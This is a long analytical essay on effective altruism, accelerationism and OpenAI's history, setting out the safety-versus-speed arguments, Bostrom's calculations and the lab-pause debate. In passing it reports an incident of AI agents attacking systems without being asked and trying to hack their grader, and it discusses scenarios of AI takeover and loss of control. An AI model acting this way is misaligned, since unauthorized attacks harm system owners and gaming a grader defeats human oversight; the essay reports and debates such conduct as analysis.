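# Effective Altruism and Accelerationism in AI Labs, and How They Shaped OpenAI

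## What effective altruism, accelerationism and OpenAI are

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion and was moving towards selling shares to the public, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its stated goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

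Accounts of how the nonprofit became that company often focus on two sets of beliefs. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and want its development slowed or steered. Accelerationism, as people in the AI industry now use the word, is the view that technical progress, including AI, should go faster. Effective altruism was an organised movement before OpenAI existed, but the accelerationist movement that people usually contrast with it appeared only in 2022, so OpenAI's history has not been one long fight between the two.

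### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with charity. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and together promised $21 million. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces the movement back to that pledge. Part of the inspiration came from the philosopher Peter Singer, who has argued since the 1970s that people have a duty to help those in extreme poverty, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What’s Effective Altruism?* (2023).

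The name "effective altruism" came two years later. MacAskill and a colleague had set up a second organisation, 80,000 Hours, to advise people on choosing careers, and the two projects needed an umbrella charity so that they could pay staff. In December 2011, seventeen people voted on a name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. They meant it to be a legal entity with no public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on.

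Effective altruism differs from ordinary philanthropy largely in its use of expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. The journalist Karen Hao gives an early example in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), from a paper MacAskill wrote in 2013. He compared a graduate who works for a charity with one who takes a lucrative job and donates. The donor might pay for two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one he would have joined, and so do twenty times as much good. MacAskill also assumed that half of what the graduate would have achieved as a charity worker would have happened without him, which raises the ratio to forty to one. MacAskill thought these figures conservative, while Hao calls them arbitrary, and the result does depend entirely on three guesses. The advice that followed,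 "earn to give", became one of the movement's best-known slogans.

Effective altruists look for causes that are large in scale, tractable (money or effort would make a difference) and neglected by everyone else. In a 2018 talk, MacAskill named three that met these criteria unusually well: global health, the abolition of factory farming, and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Existential risks include pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI. This cause matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. The term dates from about 2017, though the idea is older.

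AI also entered effective altruism through a largely American online community that had been discussing superhuman machine intelligence since before the Oxford group existed. As early as January 2003, one of the community's wikis had a page headed "EffectiveAltruism". Its contributor gave work on the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, as the best-known example. Ord and others in Oxford later read LessWrong, the blog where much of this community gathered. The two groups liked the same kind of calculation, and the online community had cared about AI all along, so it is not quite right to describe effective altruism as a poverty charity that drifted into science fiction.

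Effective altruism later attracted large sums of money. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, had created a foundation to give away most of their fortune, and in 2011 it formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that the former hedge fund employee Holden Karnofsky had founded in 2007. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in June 2017 and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. Another major funder followed, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said that MacAskill had persuaded him over lunch to earn to give. Hao cites estimates that EA-backed funding for AI safety research, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. FTX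 collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists after that but did not necessarily give up the beliefs, so it is hard to count the effective altruists inside a company. An employee who fears extinction from AI may never have been involved in the movement, or may have left it in 2022 and kept the same opinions.

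### Accelerationism

The older theory behind the word "accelerationism" had little to do with making people better off. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its dissolving forces further, and borrowed from Nietzsche the phrase "accelerate the process". Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, took up that passage in the 1990s. He delivered his best-known text, *Meltdown*, as a talk at a conference in spring 1994, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). *Meltdown* describes markets and machines as a single runaway process, a "technocapital singularity", which learns to manufacture intelligence and which no government can hold back. Land saw humanity as an obstacle to this process, and he did not mean his line "Nothing human makes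 it out of the near-future" as a warning.

The critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent of Land's theory, coined the name "accelerationism" for it in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek then adopted the word for the left in a 2013 manifesto, which argued for using capitalism's technology to get beyond capitalism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) thinks that movement has since faded. He finds that the word survives mainly among far-right extremists who use violence to speed up social conflict, and in the "upper levels of the corporate world" as effective accelerationism.

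Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first newsletter defining it, by a user who called himself "swarthy" or "zestular", to 31 May 2022. The same month, another user, Beff Jezos, announced the idea in a tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, that somewhat puzzled his peers. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

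The founders of e/acc have said openly that its name mocks effective altruism. In a volunteer's transcript of an online conversation, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that effective altruism was popular and that he and his friends decided to troll it. His collaborator, known only as bayeslord, says they drew up a set of beliefs from late-night audio chats with five or ten listeners and "put a joke label on it". Bayeslord also had a more serious motive. He says a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom made him fear that people worried about catastrophe would end up demanding global surveillance, and he saw Bankman-Fried gaining the political influence to push in that direction. (He admits that his summary of Bostrom is a very loose paraphrase.) E/acc was therefore in part a reaction to effective altruism's money and reach at their peak, so it could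 hardly have arisen much earlier.

E/acc draws partly on Land. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) credit him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they profess no particular loyalty to biological life. Other advocates of acceleration have much more ordinary aims. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who took part in the conversation with Verdon and bayeslord, called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said he wanted economic growth and more technology. He was not sure whether this made him a full member of e/acc, but it does make him an accelerationist in the broad sense, which requires no opinion about Land, thermodynamics or the fate of the species.

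When OpenAI began, "accelerationism" was a term in cultural theory, and e/acc was six and a half years away. By the time the first e/acc newsletter appeared, OpenAI had published its founding principles, taken on outside investors and lost the employees who went on to start Anthropic. Nobody involved in those decisions could have been an effective accelerationist, though some had close ties to effective altruism. People at OpenAI did want to move fast in those years. They believed that AGI would bring enormous benefits and that it mattered who built it first, and they needed money for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It would be an anachronism to treat these convictions and incentives as evidence of an accelerationist faction.

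### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces a $30 million grant, and Karnofsky joins the board.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of the principles on which it will develop AGI. Musk has left the board two months earlier.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns and leaves the nonprofit board in control. Microsoft invests $1 billion that July.
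- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former employees launch a rival, Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: The nonprofit board dismisses Altman as chief executive. He returns within days, with a largely new board.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Jan Leike, who lead the team working on control of superhuman AI, resign. Other safety staff leave during the year.
- October 2025: A recapitalisation turns the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, without the cap on returns. The nonprofit keeps about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors.
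- April and May 2026: Musk's lawsuit over the change from nonprofit to business goes to trial in Oakland, California, and fails.

Musk had asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Altman and OpenAI deny that there was such a promise.

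The same people recur throughout this history, several of them in more than one role.

| Person | Role |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder of OpenAI and its chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023 |
| Elon Musk | Co-founder and early donor; left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist; voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and left in 2024 |
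| Dario Amodei | Head of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020; now chief executive of Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Dario's sister; a vice president at OpenAI, now president of Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of GiveWell and head of Open Philanthropy; OpenAI director from 2017 to 2021; husband of Daniela Amodei |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Main funders of Open Philanthropy |
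| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher, formerly at Open Philanthropy; OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Altman |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora; voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board afterwards |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of OpenAI's team on superhuman AI; moved to Anthropic in 2024 |
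| William MacAskill and Toby Ord | Philosophers who founded Giving What We Can |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of FTX and, until its collapse, a major donor to EA causes |
| Guillaume Verdon | Physicist who co-founded e/acc as Beff Jezos |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capitalist and the best-known investor to back acceleration |

### Labels and ideology

People call themselves "effective altruists" or "e/acc". "Doomer", for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, and "decel", short for decelerationist, are mostly used by opponents. Verdon, for example, talks of a "decel psyop" in the diyhpl.us transcript. "Boomer", for someone who wants AI to boom, is the retort to "doomer".

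The labels also fit people badly. *On acceleration*, by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, divides the field into accelerationists, decels and doomers, and describes decels as people who want AI development to continue with more caution. Its example of a decel is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had called that same year for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large models. Dario Amodei is also hard to place, since in Hao's account he favours faster AI development but slower adoption. Altman has seemed sympathetic to both camps at different times. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) rejects the picture of two opposing sides, which seems right for the people who made the decisions at OpenAI.

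In this report, a lab is ideologically driven if its people's shared beliefs about AI lead it to decisions that money, rivalry and personal interest would not explain. Strong opinions among staff are not enough, so a company full of effective altruists that did exactly what its investors wanted would not qualify. A lab probably would qualify if it held back a finished product for a year when a competitor was about to launch and it had no legal or commercial reason to wait. The critic Molly White doubts that much would pass this test. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she treats effective altruism and accelerationism as a "thin philosophical veneer" over what the industry wanted to do anyway.

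The test is harder to apply to accelerationism than to effective altruism. Caution usually sets a company back, for example by reducing its revenue or its lead over a rival, so a decision made out of fear of AI tends to stand out from what a profit-seeking firm would have done. Moving fast is usually profitable, so a lab run by convinced accelerationists might release the same products on the same days as one run by people who merely wanted to be rich. An outsider would need private letters or sworn testimony to tell them apart.

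## The effective altruist case for caution

Effective altruists who want AI to develop more slowly usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive today.
2. Human extinction would prevent all of those future lives, and there could be a vast number of them.
3. Advanced AI could cause human extinction.
4. Safety work now, or a slower pace of development, would make extinction less likely.

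Conclusion: making AI safe matters more than getting it soon.

Longtermists believe that future people matter, and they can hardly deny that extinction would prevent those people from ever living. Most of the dispute is about whether AI could kill everyone and whether anything people do now would change the odds.

Effective altruists fear that developers will build systems more capable than people without being able to control them. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident was a small, real case of the loss of control that effective altruists had been predicting. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same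 faults could take over the entire internet, though even that would be a long way from extinction.

Many AI researchers share the fear. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These figures are guesses about something that has never happened, and expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster, but they show that the concern reaches well beyond effective altruists and the companies' staff.

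### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known numerical version of the argument is in Nick Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with what looks like a case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom takes one estimate that a planet-sized computer could get 10⁴² operations per second out of each star, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. At those rates, each star could run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a person can be simulated. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

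A utilitarian who considered only this part of the argument would be an accelerationist, because getting humanity to the stars one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom then adds the chance that humanity never gets there at all. Suppose the whole future is worth V, spread evenly over T years. A delay of d years loses at most V × d/T, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains V × 0.01. The gain is larger as long as d is less than 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion, the break-even delay is ten million years. Bostrom therefore says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

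V cancels out of this comparison, so the result is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. The size of the population matters when a donor compares extinction with, say, malaria, but the choice between safety and speed depends on the future being vastly longer than any delay people could cause. On the same figures, a ten-year halt to AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

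Bostrom is fairly open about his assumptions, the most important of which is that creating additional happy people is good. Someone who thinks morality concerns only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, would see extinction as cutting an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives of 2003. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease. He also admits that such a person should care a good deal about the speed of technological progress, since delay could deprive people now alive of the chance to use life-extending technology. Accelerationists have since made this point central to their case.

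Another assumption is that a life in the distant future counts for about as much as a life now. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold even if future goods are discounted somewhat, but the figure of ten million years does not hold at an ordinary discount rate. If value shrinks by 1% for each year into the future, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay.

The paper compares delay with a reduction in risk, but Bostrom does not try to show that delaying a technology reduces its risk. The case for delaying AI needs a separate argument for that. The phrase "astronomical waste" has also changed meaning since the paper. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, it now typically means the loss from never expanding into space, or expanding badly, rather than the loss from expanding late.

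### Why the order of inventions matters

Effective altruists put more weight on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, than on slowing all technology equally. A uniform slowdown would leave humanity facing the same dangers in the same order, only later. A vaccine platform, for example, is far more valuable if it exists before an engineered virus does. In AI, the protective side includes alignment research and methods for seeing what a model is doing internally, and the dangerous side is roughly the growth of general capability.

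By this standard, the value of a pause depends on the work people do during it. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei used that point to explain why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 but wanted one in 2026. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks studying their alignment risks would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

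This makes differential development harder to carry out than to define. If the best safety research needs the most capable models, nobody can finish the protective work before starting the dangerous work. The argument also gives a lab that worries about AI a respectable reason to stay at the frontier, where the revenue is. Amodei's account of 2023 also leaves out that governments could have spent those three years on laws and inspection. He now lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

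Competition discourages AI developers from putting safety first. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists an "AI race" among the main sources of catastrophic risk. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but a developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff while the others carry on. So each keeps going, and the safety work that takes longest is the easiest to cut.

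*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope that reckless companies will also be bad at their jobs and fall behind. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about and downplayed a flaw in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants of their industries. These examples show that markets do not reliably punish cutting corners in time, though two cases cannot show that it usually benefits companies.

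People inside the labs describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever was among those who added a supporting comment.

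### Steering a lab or stopping it

Effective altruists who accept these arguments have disagreed for years about whether to work for AI companies. One camp wants careful people to join, fund or found labs so they can steer them, as Open Philanthropy tried to do with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. The other thinks that joining a lab speeds up the race, whatever the new employee intends.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of steering. Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong, rather than being fixed. He also argues that a careful company can change its competitors through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they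 turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's recollection, and the company he runs gains if people believe it. Some support comes from *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique that calls Anthropic's approach deeply flawed but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei concedes the main objection to his position, writing that a lab has more influence on the others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe AI is possible.

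Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives a different reason for keeping careful people in the labs. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that they should resign. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C applies if nobody manages to arrange one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would spend those months on alignment research, using AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before the less careful company caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but thinks it may be the best one left if the race cannot be stopped, and that it would fail if all the conscientious people had already resigned.

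Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded, think it hardly matters which company builds superhuman AI first. Their position is in the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if present methods would produce a superhuman AI that nobody can control, it would kill everyone, however careful the company that built it.

A person can oppose joining without being that pessimistic. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) starts from the ordinary presumption that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, so the burden of proof lies with those who continue. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause is far from certain and that people should prepare for its failure, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable calls to stop to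 help even if a pause fails, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C resembles the reasoning of a nationalist who wants America to win the race, who holds that powerful AI is dangerous, that his own side is good, and that his side should therefore accelerate. Buterin thinks Alexander's plan sounds much wiser but comes to "basically the exact same thing". In a reply quoted by Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander insists that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. This answers the charge that he wants a race, but until the promised pause, an outsider would see the careful companies accelerating, just as Buterin describes.

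Another objection is that people in the labs treat the race as given when it is partly their own doing. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that one of the companies' motives is "If we don't do it, somebody else will", according to openparliament.ca. He thinks they are wrong to assume the race can't be stopped, because it depends on huge quantities of computer chips and the energy to run them. If nobody in the world could get those, no company would have to trust the others to hold back.

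Quitting an AI lab can draw public attention to the risk, though it is unclear whether that attention leads to a pause. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The copy of his post in Ben Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (2026) shows 167 million views. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias recalls that he thought little of the news at first, but that it became a huge national story in the wake of a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face. By quitting when he did, Coxon drew more attention to the risk than he could plausibly have drawn from inside.

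Much of the disagreement is about how much time alignment needs and how much a leading lab could provide. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years are necessary, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use. If that is right, Plan C would provide very little time for alignment work.

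Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle position in which a lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The lab would lose some of its lead but could still compete later. Irving thinks Alexander's objections work only against the cruder plan in which a company shuts down regardless of what others do.

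Anthropic's actual promise in November 2026 was much smaller. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) had already compared Amodei's September proposal to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous point. The waits would then total 84 days, whereas Amodei had said that an extra year or two would make a real difference.

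Effective altruism can therefore influence a lab in ways that do not look cautious. Wanting to lower the risk of extinction could lead a person either to join Anthropic or to resign from it.

### Small probabilities and uncertain effects

Bostrom's method can favour projects with a very small chance of success. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²³ future lives saves a hundred billion in expectation, more than ten times the number of people alive. By that calculation, almost any speculative project with large enough stakes outweighs almost any ordinary good deed. Philosophers call the willingness to accept this conclusion fanaticism. Bostrom acknowledges the implication, writing that for someone who maximises expected utility, a large enough benefit "could more than make up for the remote prospects of success".

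The usual reply is that the probabilities for AI are not small. If the researchers in the 2024 survey are roughly right, lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save about 80 million of the eight billion people now living, in expectation, even without counting future generations. This seems a good answer, though a single donor or employee may still change the risk by only a minuscule amount. But leaving out the far future also removes the justification for a ten-million-year delay, so the lives that caution might save have to be weighed against those that faster medical progress might save.

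A harder problem is whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions so far ahead. The effects of most actions fade or scatter within a few generations. Longtermists answer that extinction is an exception because it is permanent. A person who prevents it this decade has to believe that the next million years would be worth having, but does not have to forecast them.

That reply holds for survival itself, but it doesn't establish which actions make survival more likely. Alexander and Mowshowitz agree on most of the premises but disagree about whether a safety researcher who resigns from a lab makes extinction more or less likely. Astronomical stakes make the decision feel more important, but they don't help determine which choice is right, and a choice that makes extinction more likely would be astronomically bad.

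### Could utilitarians prefer a world without humans?

In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks attacked the argument, though he shares the fear of AI behind it. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), he claims that utilitarian reasoning could end up favouring the replacement of humans. Utilitarians count wellbeing equally, whatever kind of being has it. Future AIs might be "super-beneficiaries", able to turn the same resources into far more wellbeing than people can. If so, the universe with the most wellbeing could have few humans or none.

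Bostrom's 2003 paper gives this some support. He defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include machines, and he counted simulated minds in his larger estimate. By his figures, a supercluster could hold a thousand trillion times as many simulated minds as biological humans. Hendrycks therefore separates existential risk from "hx-risk", the risk of human extinction. A utilitarian could work sincerely against existential risk and still tolerate a good deal of hx-risk.

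Hendrycks thinks this matters because people with roots in effective altruism hold senior alignment jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He imagines the public voting to keep AIs under human control. Utilitarians in a lab might think the vote would lock in a worse future, and release AIs that share their values to prevent it. He cites one utilitarian philosopher who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". He also cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior.

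This is thin evidence for what Hendrycks calls an insider threat. Critch's figure is one man's estimate. Much of the rest concerns who shared a house with whom or married whom, which shows that these people know each other but is little evidence of whether they would accept extinction. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them would endorse it, but he claims that someone who did not want extinction might still accept a risk of it for the sake of a much larger good. He fairly describes where the theory can lead, but he gives no example of anyone at a lab acting on it.

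Effective altruists have several answers. The most practical is that an unaligned AI would pursue whatever goals its training gave it, and there is no reason to expect those to include anyone's happiness, so a utilitarian who hoped for blissful machines would want as much caution as anyone else. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything, and if they cannot, replacing humans would destroy everything a utilitarian values. Keeping humanity alive would also use only a tiny fraction of the resources in Bostrom's supercluster, so even an enthusiast for digital minds has little to gain from human extinction. These replies are strong against a careless handover but weaker against the case Hendrycks describes, in which the AIs seem well aligned with utilitarian values and the public wants to keep them under control.

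Others defend impartiality itself. They argue that slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too, so an unwelcome conclusion doesn't prove the principle wrong. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Eigenism avoids replacement, but critics ask what stops it from being used to excuse nationalism or worse.

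Some people within effective altruism make the reverse complaint, that the usual case for delaying AI is not utilitarian enough. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, whereas an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. Bostrom's calculation applies to the asteroid, but it applies to the AI only if that civilisation would be worth much less than a human one, for instance because its members felt nothing or wanted the wrong things. Effective altruists who use his calculation to argue for slowing AI need to defend that premise, but they often leave it unstated. Most people would say that letting everyone die is wrong whatever comes afterwards. That is a good reason for caution, but it is based on concern for people alive now, and some of them will die waiting for AI's benefits if it is delayed.

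## The accelerationist case for speed

Accelerationists give at least five different reasons for building AI quickly:

1. AI will save lives, so people die for every year it is late.
2. Physics favours the growth of intelligence, and people should help it along.
3. Spreading AI widely stops any government or company from using it to rule everyone else.
4. If careful developers hold back, a rival, usually China, will build it first.
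5. Starting early and releasing AI in steps is safer than a sudden jump later on.

A person can easily accept one of these arguments and reject the others, though people often treat them as one. For example, the argument for starting early is meant for people who fear extinction, and most of them would reject the argument from physics.

### Deaths from delay

Marc Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". His examples of avoidable deaths include car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

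Most of the manifesto is about economic growth. Andreessen says that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Nordhaus's finding is a good reason to think that a useful invention does far more good than its inventor's profits reflect. But Andreessen doesn't mention that the inventor of a harmful technology may also bear little of the harm.

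A writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Accelerationists can answer the first question. Few people want to slow medical research, but a halt to training large models would probably slow it anyway, because researchers use the same general models for medicine as for everything else. The second question is harder for them, because Andreessen gives no estimate of the danger and lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. If delaying a cure is murder, then so is rushing out an AI that kills people, and he needs to compare the deaths each would cause.

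About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. If AI would end all these deaths, a one-year delay would mean 62 million more of them. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by roughly 7.6 points.

This assumption is about as favourable to speed as an assumption could be, since nobody anywhere would die of old age, war or accident again. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.076 points. If it gave each dying person ten more years, the threshold would be about 0.15 points, because extinction would cost the average person around 50 years. (A lag between the AI and the cures makes no difference, as delaying one delays the other.)

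Even on the generous assumption, the result depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should accept a year's delay if the safety work done in that year removes about a thirteenth of the risk. Someone who puts it at 1% would need that work to remove three quarters of the risk, and someone who puts it at 0.5% could never justify waiting a year. Accelerationists are probably right that delay costs lives, but it may still be worthwhile. Counting future generations would outweigh everything else in the calculation, as it did in Bostrom's 2003 paper.

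### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom has since made a much more detailed calculation for people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he leaves future generations for another paper. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

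His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI immediately kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

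(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is easy to misread, because it applies only when the alternative is to go without superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. He therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research makes AI less dangerous. The best delay in years is then

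t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of extinction if the launch is today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains each year. The formula gives a delay of about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives about nine years.

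These short delays depend partly on a simplification. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which is what 40 years of remaining life would imply if people were equally likely to die at any age. The actual death rate is 0.76%, because most people are some way from old age. With that rate, the eight months in the first example become about eleven years. This estimate is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but a person who cares only about them could reasonably want to wait for years.

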